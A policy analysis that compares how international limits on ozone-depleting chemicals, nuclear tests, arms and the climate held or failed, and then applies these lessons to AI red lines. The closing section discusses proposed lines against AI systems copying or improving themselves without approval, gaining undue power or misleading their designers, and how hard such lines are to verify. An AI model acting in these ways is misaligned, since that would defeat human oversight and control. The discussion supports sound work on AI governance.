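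The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use was growing by 10 to 15% a year when the parties, meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, agreed to limit them. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, most developing countries by 80% by 2045, and the rest by 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption peaked in 2023. The secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the original controls may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an Earth Negotiations Bulletin analysis quoted by IISD.

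### How the parties change a limit

Changes to the Protocol's limits start with an assessment. The parties must review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the technology and cost of alternatives. The technology panel draws many of its members from companies that make or use the chemicals. These members know which chemicals their industries can do without, but some also have an interest in what the panel concludes.

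A timetable from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) shows how long the 2026 scientific assessment takes. Authors finished second drafts in January, outside experts reviewed them from late April, and a panel met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary. Between full reports, the panel's chairs bring urgent findings to the parties' meetings, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

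Any party can then propose a tighter schedule. The secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. According to the text reproduced by Japan's trade ministry, METI, the parties must seek consensus first and may vote only as a last resort. A proposal put to a vote needs a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. Under the 1987 rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users something close to a veto. The London Amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

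An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical already on the Protocol's list. It binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to approve it. A lawyer explained this rule to negotiators in March 1990, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. The parties then used it for the London adjustments, which they agreed on 29 June 1990 and which took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A government cannot refuse an adjustment while it remains in the treaty, but it can leave the whole treaty on a year's notice.

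The parties can add a new chemical only by amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs. The other 23 have no HFC limits under the Protocol.

Under this arrangement, tighter limits take effect by default once the parties have agreed on them. No legislature had a chance to block the 1996 date for CFCs, whereas the US Senate could keep the nuclear test ban treaty out of force. The procedure also allows adjustments that loosen limits, but adjustments have overwhelmingly tightened them.

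### Trade limits and the fund

A country that stayed outside the Protocol could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. To prevent this, the parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993, and later extended the import ban to products such as refrigerators. A non-party could escape the bans by showing it complied with the limits anyway. As membership grew, staying out meant losing most of the world market.

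Trade limits alone did not persuade China and India to join, since they had done little to cause the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. In London, the developed countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

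Funding has caused friction from the beginning. In 1992 France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments and, with some other Western countries, tried to move the fund into a facility run by the World Bank. A Malaysian delegate called it "meaningless" to close a fund that developing countries trusted, and the parties made the fund permanent. In July 2026, Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* reported that the technology panel had estimated the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion. That November, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The secretariat called this adequate, but it is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate.

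### Russia misses the deadline

Any party can report another country, or itself, to an Implementation Committee of ten governments. The committee investigates and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. The parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's treaty privileges, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other parties.

In 1995 Russia and several other countries in the region announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Russia's economy had collapsed, and it was still making CFCs for itself and its neighbours. The parties kept the deadline. They recorded that Russia would be in breach, asked for a detailed plan and annual data, and supported international funding for the switch away from CFCs. They also restricted Russia's CFC exports to other former Soviet states, over its objections. The Global Environment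 Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, made its funding conditional on Russia's cooperation with the committee. Donor governments later paid through the World Bank to close the remaining plants, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

David Victor, the political scientist who later criticised the 2°C goal, studied the non-compliance procedure in the 1990s and thought that conditional funding had influenced Russia more than the committee's formal powers had. Russia received lenient treatment, but the limit still held for everyone else because nobody pretended that Russia had complied. Reagan's certifications, by contrast, gave Pakistan more time by obscuring whether it had crossed the line.

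### The methyl bromide exemptions

The parties had more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. In 1997 they agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005. The agreement allowed "critical use" exemptions when a grower had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market.

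American growers argued that the alternatives cost more and worked less well, and the US government took up their case. The parties could not settle the exemptions at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold a special one in March 2004. For 2005, when the phase-out was due to take effect, they allowed the United States to use about 37% of its 1991 amount, more than the 30% cap of the previous two years. New production still could not exceed 30%, so the rest had to come from stocks.

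The limit eroded in a familiar way. The parties kept the 2005 deadline but granted exemptions from it, on evidence that compliance would be expensive. However, each exemption lasted only a year, and a technical committee reviewed every application and often recommended less than the country had asked for. By 2016 the American exemption was below 1% of the 1991 level. Countries continued to submit a few applications long after the deadline, and an Ozone Secretariat document list includes the committee's final report on the 2024 round.

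A second exemption, which has no end date, lets exporters fumigate goods with methyl bromide to keep pests from crossing borders. They use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year this way. Trading partners often require the treatment, so no government could easily give it up alone.

### CFC-11 after the phase-out

By 2010 no country could legally make CFC-11, once the standard gas for blowing insulating foam, except for narrow exempted purposes. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators would keep leaking it for decades, but those emissions should have declined slowly.

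Scientists can check this by measuring the air far from any factory. The method is a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed naturally + change in the total

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or about 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in one year, someone must have released about 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 35,000 tonnes the next year, emissions have risen by about 15,000 tonnes, even though the concentration is still falling.

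In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline in the gas's concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Their models suggested that a shift in the winds that carry CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it could account for part of the slowdown. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and that the source was probably in eastern Asia.

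Two monitoring stations, on a South Korean island and a Japanese island, happened to lie downwind of eastern China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used the stations' records and models of the wind to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and some of the companies thought it made better foam.

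China's government reported finding only small amounts in its own inspections, but it raided factories and stepped up enforcement. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about 18,000 tonnes less than the year before and close to the 2008–2012 average. The parties never formally declared China in breach. If the illegal use has ended for good, it will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery by only a year or so.

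The case shows both the strengths and the gaps of the Protocol's verification. Scientists with no enforcement role detected illegal production that national reports had missed, but only after several years. Nobody has firmly located the rest of the increase, partly because large regions have no suitable monitoring stations. In November 2026 the parties discussed building stations in the global South but could not agree on the terms for host countries. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

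Observed levels of HFC-23 also exceed what countries' reports would predict, and this discrepancy is still unresolved. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas and a by-product of making another refrigerant. The parties responded in November by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### The state of the ozone layer

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. It also repeats the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

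The newest assessment updates that work and examines what would happen to ozone if governments sprayed particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and estimated that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. The ozone hole would be a poor basis for a legal limit because it varies so much with the weather. The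 Protocol limits production instead, so officials can judge compliance every year without waiting for a long-term trend to become clear.

The largest remaining gap is an exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories convert into other products such as plastics. The London Amendment of 1990 left chemicals "entirely used as feedstock" out of the definition of production, on the assumption that factories would consume them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found higher than expected emissions from these uses. Rising feedstock emissions and debris from spacecraft could delay ozone recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties put off a decision on feedstocks in 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

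### Good design or an easy problem

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the Protocol succeeded mainly because its benefits exceeded its costs, above all for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he cites an EPA estimate from the 1980s that the original Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin-cancer deaths. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. These figures depend heavily on the value the EPA put on lives saved far in the future, but the benefits of acting alone would have exceeded the costs even if the agency had overstated them tenfold. For the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Sunstein cites an estimate of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in benefits. He thinks this difference largely explains why the United States supported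 the Montreal Protocol but not Kyoto.

Several facts support him. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, without any treaty. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to persuade or police. The same companies expected to sell the substitutes. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the Protocol required, which suggests they were following their own interests.

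Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, gives more credit to the treaty's design. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he accepts that the benefits were very large but argues that countries still had a reason to leave the cuts to others, and that factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The trade limits removed most of the gain from staying out. They were also credible, because a country that refused to trade with a non-party protected its own industry and kept its cuts from being undone elsewhere. In contrast, carrying out most of the threats in earlier cases would have hurt whoever made them, as a strike on Syria would have hurt Obama. The fund made joining worthwhile for countries that would otherwise have lost by it.

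Which countries joined, and when, fits Barrett's explanation better than Sunstein's. Sunstein's figures show why the United States wanted a treaty, but not why China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined after the developed countries had promised to pay.

The treaty only partly explains the availability of substitutes for CFCs. They were not ready in 1987. Chemical companies had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed once it was coming. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water or skip the cleaning, and some saved money. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's technology panel sped this up by bringing engineers together to identify what was feasible. In his account, their findings gave the parties grounds to tighten the limits, and the tighter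 limits created a market for more alternatives. But this could only work if cheap substitutes were possible, and in 1987 nobody knew that there would be so many.

Methyl bromide is the best comparison with CFCs because the same parties controlled both, using the same panels and trade rules. But thousands of farmers used methyl bromide, rather than a few manufacturers, and their alternatives were worse. The parties loosened the limit when the deadline came and took another decade to restore it. This is strong evidence that the Protocol's design could not have phased out CFCs if they had been equally hard to replace. The design still mattered with methyl bromide, since growers had to reapply for exemptions every year and justify each request, and the exemptions shrank until hardly any were left.

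## Which features went with lines that held

The loosening of the methyl bromide limit suggests that a good procedure is not enough to make a limit hold. We can use the other cases to check precision, monitoring, automatic penalties and the other features in the same way.

The table compares eleven limits. The cost of acting is the cost to whoever had to enforce the limit or, if it was a promise, keep it.

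| Limit | Kind of line | Precision | Who measured | Who had to act | Cost of acting | Rule for revision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian chemical weapons, 2012 | Threat | Low | US intelligence, UN inspectors | US president | High | None | Attacks continued, but Syria gave up its declared stockpile |
| Pakistan, no nuclear device, 1985 | Threat written into law | Low | US intelligence | US president, by refusing to certify | High until Soviet troops left Afghanistan | New act of Congress | Pakistan built the parts, and aid ended in 1990 |
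| Iran, one bomb's worth of 20% uranium, 2012 | Threat | Fairly high | IAEA | Israel | High | None | Held for 14 months, but Iran passed it years later |
| Iran, 3.67% and 300 kg, 2015 | Promise backed by a threat | High | IAEA | Any party to the deal | High for the Europeans, who hoped to save the deal | Expiry dates | Held until after the US left |
| Nuclear tests, 150 kilotons, 1974 | Mutual promise | High | Each side's seismologists | Both governments | Low | Further negotiation | Probably held, despite American accusations |
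| Nuclear tests, zero, 1996 | Mutual promise | High, except for tiny experiments | International network | Each government | Low for the older nuclear powers | Further negotiation | Only North Korea has tested openly since 1998 |
| Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km, 1987 | Mutual promise | High | Inspectors until 2001, then intelligence | The other government | High, because leaving freed the offender | Further negotiation | Removed the missiles, but Russia built a new one and the US left |
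| 1,550 strategic warheads, 2010 | Mutual promise | High | Inspectors until 2020, then intelligence | The other government | High, for the same reason | One extension of up to five years | Broadly held, then expired |
| Warming of 1.5°C, 2015 | Collective target | Clear number, unclear baseline and timing | Climate scientists | All governments, but none in particular | High | Review every five years | Now allows decades of overshoot |
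| CFCs, 1987 | Mutual promise with trade penalties | High | Governments' reports, air measurements | All parties | Low | Regular review and binding votes | Parties tightened it and mostly kept it |
| Methyl bromide, 1997 | Mutual promise with trade penalties | High, apart from exemptions | Governments' reports, air measurements | All parties | High for growers | Regular review, plus yearly exemptions | Loosened at the deadline, then largely restored |

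### Precision

A precise limit makes it clear whether someone has crossed it, but doesn't give anyone a reason to stay within it or to punish a breach. Each country could compare its yearly CFC figures with its limit and see whether it had complied. Iran's 3.67% enrichment limit was just as precise, but it lasted little more than a year after the United States abandoned the nuclear deal.

Obama's vague red line in Syria led to the removal of the country's declared chemicals, but the vagueness contributed little. Before the removal, Obama had threatened a strike, and American and Russian negotiators had replaced his remark with a detailed list of obligations and deadlines.

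Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, advises in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014) against being vague about the forbidden act and the punishment at the same time. Obama's 2012 warning was vague about both, and it did not prevent gas attacks. Netanyahu was much clearer about the forbidden stage of enrichment than about what Israel would do, and Iran stayed below his line for as long as he needed it to. But Reagan's letter to Zia was also exact about the act and vague about the penalty, and Pakistan ignored it.

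Some broader evidence supports being clear about the act. The political scientist Clifton Morgan and colleagues compiled data on threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. In 74% of the threats, the government specified what it wanted, and those threats succeeded more often than the rest. But governments may state their demands more clearly when they expect the target to accept them, so the clarity may not have caused the success.

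An opinion article in The Hill recommends the opposite approach, crediting Eisenhower with deterring China over Taiwan and the Soviet Union over Berlin without specifying which acts would bring which response. Such vagueness probably works best when nobody doubts the declarer's strength, and it can leave allies guessing. In *The Thick Red Line* (2017), Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the United States bungled the execution of its policy after Ghouta, whether or not the policy was wise, and needlessly harmed its relations with France.

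The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that precision also has drawbacks. The 1963 test ban treaty covered two or three pages, while the later strategic arms reduction treaty, START, was the size of a telephone book. Detailed rules leave less room for rival interpretations, but they also create loopholes, as tax codes do, and only a few experts may understand them. They quote the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a line in the law means "you intentionally may come as close to it as you can". They also note that NATO has proved remarkably durable, although its members promise only in general terms to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack.

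### Monitoring

After air measurements exposed illegal production of CFC-11, China raided factories. Detection and American protests did not stop Russia from deploying the 9M729 missile. China could end its breach by policing small foam companies, whereas Russia would have had to give up a weapon it wanted.

Not every limit that held had accurate monitoring. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests probably held even though the US Air Force's monitoring centre overestimated Soviet yields for years.

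Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. They cite the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" The reaction may depend partly on who does the measuring. This varies greatly between treaties, as Dai observes, and most theories of international institutions have paid it little attention. Russia could dismiss American intelligence reports on the 9M729 missile as a rival's accusation, but China found it harder to dismiss air measurements from South Korea and Japan that scientists had published.

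### Automatic consequences

The Pressler amendment's automatic penalty depended on whether the president was willing to certify Pakistan, and it took effect only when a president stopped doing so.

The 2015 deal with Iran had a similar weakness, because UN sanctions could return only if a party complained, and Britain, France and Germany waited six years after Iran's first breach to complain. Making a penalty automatic moves the decision to punish to an earlier step, where someone has to make a finding or a complaint.

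This can help if whoever must take that step wants to act. Under the old world trade rules, the losing country could block both the ruling against it and any retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, reversed the rule, so that the injured country could retaliate unless every member agreed to stop it. An injured exporter has a commercial reason to complain, which the three European governments lacked in Iran's case. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the lower trade barriers of the 1990s without this change. However, the United States later obstructed the process by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. From December 2019 the WTO's appeals body could not hear cases, so a losing country could stall a ruling by appealing.

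### Cheap substitutes

Manufacturers found affordable replacements for CFCs, while strawberry growers struggled to replace methyl bromide. Weapons laboratories could use computer simulations and subcritical experiments in place of nuclear tests. Across these three cases, people tended to give up what the limit prohibited more easily when a substitute was available.

Syria is the exception. Chlorine was a cheap substitute for sarin, and Syria could lawfully possess it for peaceful uses but not as a weapon. Assad's forces kept gassing people with it after handing over most of their nerve agents. A substitute supports a limit only if using it avoids the harm the limit is meant to prevent. HFCs avoided damage to the ozone layer but warmed the climate, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol later had to limit them too.

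Wind and solar power are now cheap too, but the world is still going to pass 1.5°C of warming, because they arrived late and do not replace every use of fossil fuels. Owners of existing mines and power stations also lose money if they have to close them early, however cheap the alternative.

### Competing priorities

A declarer is more likely to carry out a threat when no more important goal conflicts with doing so. Pakistan fits this pattern best. The United States needed its help in Afghanistan, and US presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device until Soviet troops had left. But even when a threat is carried out, the target may decide that the punishment is worth bearing. The United States suspended aid in April 1979, before the Soviet invasion, and Pakistan continued its nuclear programme. The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions it had threatened against Iran,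 and Iran kept enriching uranium.

The target's motives, which Lebovic thinks analysts neglect, may therefore matter as much as the declarer's priorities. But motives are much harder to put in a table than percentages, and analysts can explain almost any outcome by inferring afterwards what the target must have wanted.

A record of punishing earlier breaches might make a threat more believable, but scholars still dispute how much reputation matters.

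### A revision rule agreed in advance

The parties to the Montreal Protocol set their rules for revision in 1987, before anyone knew how far the CFC limits would have to fall, and later used those rules to tighten the limits. They also wrote the rule for methyl bromide exemptions years before the deadline, and American growers used it to get the limit loosened. New START's negotiators also set the rules for extension in advance, but they allowed only one extension, so the treaty expired when the two governments had no replacement.

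The limits on nuclear tests became stricter without any comparable procedure. Governments had to negotiate a new treaty each time, and they moved from 150 kilotons to zero after the major powers had lost much of their need to test. A procedure agreed in advance doesn't determine whether a limit will tighten or loosen, but it can make a tighter limit easier to adopt once governments want one, and it makes changes harder to hide.

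### Whether governments only accept easy limits

Several of these limits held largely because they were easy to keep. Downs and colleagues suspect that this is true of most treaties, which would make high rates of compliance misleading. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at 15 in a district that has not. The numbers are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals make no difference, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

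Governments also rarely spend years negotiating a limit they expect everyone to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they promised little. Downs and colleagues therefore compare treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II was shallow by this standard. It let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% between 1979 and 1985, and the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%.

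They use a simple model to explain why deeper limits should need stronger enforcement. Two countries agree to cut their tariffs. Each benefits from the agreement but could gain more for a while by cheating, and the other can respond by suspending the agreement for n periods. Cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Here G is the immediate gain from cheating, L is the benefit that the cheating country loses in each period of suspension, and d is the weight it gives to each period relative to the one before. Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95. Two periods of suspension then deter cheating if G is no more than about 1.85 times L, and permanent suspension deters it if G is no more than 19 times L. As the tariff cuts become deeper, G rises faster than L. In their example, which starts from tariffs of 100%, two periods of suspension can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent suspension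 cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of oil pollution from tankers fits the argument. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly every owner complied despite the expense. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. But tanks are also much easier to inspect than mid-ocean discharges, so the improvement may owe as much to monitoring as to punishment.

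Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. That description fits the original 50% cut better than the complete phase-out that followed, especially in developing countries. Sunstein's figures support their view for the United States. But if Barrett is right that the trade limits removed most of the gain from staying outside the treaty, its good design was part of the reason governments had little incentive to cheat.

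They acknowledge that the 1987 missile treaty and START required much larger changes without strong penalties. They hesitate to treat these as counterexamples because the Soviet system that built the missiles was collapsing, which makes it hard to estimate what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This caution is reasonable, but it makes their theory harder to disprove.

### Breaches without bad faith

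Downs and colleagues were answering a more optimistic group of scholars that included Chayes and Chayes, who had argued three years earlier that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of money or expertise, or the years an economy may need to adjust. For example, four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, and punishing them would have achieved little.

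This also helps explain the difference between the nuclear test limits and the climate limits. Any government can refrain from setting off a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but to cut emissions it has to change what millions of people and companies do.

Chayes and Chayes add that a limit can survive some breaches. American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the limit still restrains traffic. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border, although a treaty limiting missile defences required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the Soviet Union had earlier placed radars as far as 400 km inland, and some observers thought the lack of an American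 reaction had encouraged it to build farther inland.

Lack of capacity could explain Russia's late CFC phase-out, and ambiguity could explain the dispute over whether Pakistan "possessed" a bomb. Neither explains Pakistan's secret enrichment above 5%, Russia's 9M729 missile or the breaches that Iran announced in advance. Chayes and Chayes could answer that such cases are famous because they are unusual, but they concede that nobody can measure how often states comply. For example, they ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

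Downs and colleagues cite the naval treaty that the leading powers negotiated after the First World War. The United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. All the navies had the ability to comply. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is also difficult for the optimists to explain, because its text was clear and states with greater political capacity did not comply better than others.

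The two sides agree that governments make weaker promises when they doubt that others will comply. Chayes and Chayes see a weak first agreement as a start that governments can build on, while Downs and colleagues expect progress to stop unless enforcement improves. The Montreal Protocol gives each side some support, because it began with a modest cut and grew stricter, but also had trade penalties from the start.

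### How much eleven cases can support

Even with only two values each, the six features in the table could combine in 64 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of those. The cases also overlap, since the United States had a part in nearly all of them, three were agreements between Washington and Moscow, and two belong to the same protocol. Most are well known because something went wrong, so the sample leaves out limits that nobody tried to cross. The outcomes are also partly matters of judgment. Someone who counted only formal breaches would record Netanyahu's line as a success.

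Iran's 3.67% limit was precise and closely inspected but did not hold, so those features do not guarantee that a limit will last. Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show how much precision or inspection improves the odds.

Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because more of the circumstances stay the same. CFCs and methyl bromide came under the same treaty but differed greatly in how easily users could replace them. The Pressler amendment stayed in force throughout, and presidents stopped certifying Pakistan once the war in Afghanistan no longer gave them such a strong reason to keep aid flowing, although the evidence of a bomb had also become stronger by then. Both comparisons suggest that the sacrifice needed to keep a limit mattered a great deal, but two are too few to show how large that sacrifice has to be before the limit fails.

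## How red lines declared for AI compare with these precedents

Most red lines for AI are promises that companies make about their own products. They resemble a moratorium on nuclear tests more than Obama's threat to Syria, because whoever declares them gives something up by keeping them. Scientists and campaigners have also asked governments for binding international limits, but governments have not agreed on any.

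### Who has declared lines for AI

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to take specified precautions, or to stop, if a model shows a specified capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a novice well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting this advice, and store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both would have to withhold the model, and probably pause work on more capable ones.

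The ideal test would compare people who try to build a biological weapon with the model's help and people who try without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so developers use substitutes. They can have volunteers attempt similarly difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless germ, which is slow and expensive, or they can ask the model biology questions. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous in this way, but a good score doesn't show that it is. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the precautions apply once tests indicate that a model is getting close to the capability.

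Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have since joined them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

In March 2024, scientists at a meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposed red lines for everyone. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. It also holds that no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross these lines. The scientists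 could not enforce the lines. They asked governments to register the most powerful models and to give countries access to world markets only if their rules passed an international audit, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, but endorses no specific line and leaves the wording to negotiators. Leaving the lines open made the call easier to sign, but the signatories may therefore disagree about where any line should go.

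By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. They came closest in September, when leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but specifies no thresholds. The United States and China did not sign. The same week President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). American executives then signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House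 meeting* (2026).

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers among them promised mechanisms for shutting down their models. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French group that helps run the Global Call, complained that it is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave governments a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that deadline, the framework could come nearly eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

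*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. But a bid for dominance has no obvious starting point, and governments would have to infer that one was under way from intelligence about chips, buildings and staff. Israel and the United States had years of inspectors' measurements of Iran's uranium and still disagreed in 2025 about whether Iran was building a weapon.

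### Two thresholds examined

The first red line in the Beijing statement is that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This is a good focal point for copying, because any unapproved copy crosses the line. "Improve" is less precise, since a system that rewrites its own instructions to work faster has arguably improved itself. "Explicit human approval" is also unclear, and could mean consent to each step or a manager's signature on a year's research plan.

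Outsiders could not easily check this line either, since the evidence would be on the developer's own computers. The statement deals with this by requiring developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The larger problem is that a company could have its models build ever more capable successors without crossing the line, as long as it approved every step. Pakistan could similarly enrich uranium without crossing any of the four limits Reagan gave Zia in 1982.

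Some of the other Beijing lines are weaker. No instrument can detect when a system has "unduly" increased its influence. The line on cyberattacks requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so nobody could establish a breach until after the damage.

The second text, a threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns models that could speed up AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The threshold has a number and, unlike the 1.5°C limit, a fixed baseline. But the choice of a doubling is arbitrary, because nothing distinguishes it from an increase of 80%. AI progress also has no agreed unit.

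Suppose an index of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and then by 24 points in the year after a company started using a new model. The company also bought many more computers that year, so its analysts have to judge how much of the extra 14 points came from the model. If they attribute 11 points to it, the model has raised the pace to 2.1 times the old rate and crossed the threshold, but if they attribute only 6, the pace is 1.6 times the old rate and well short of the threshold.

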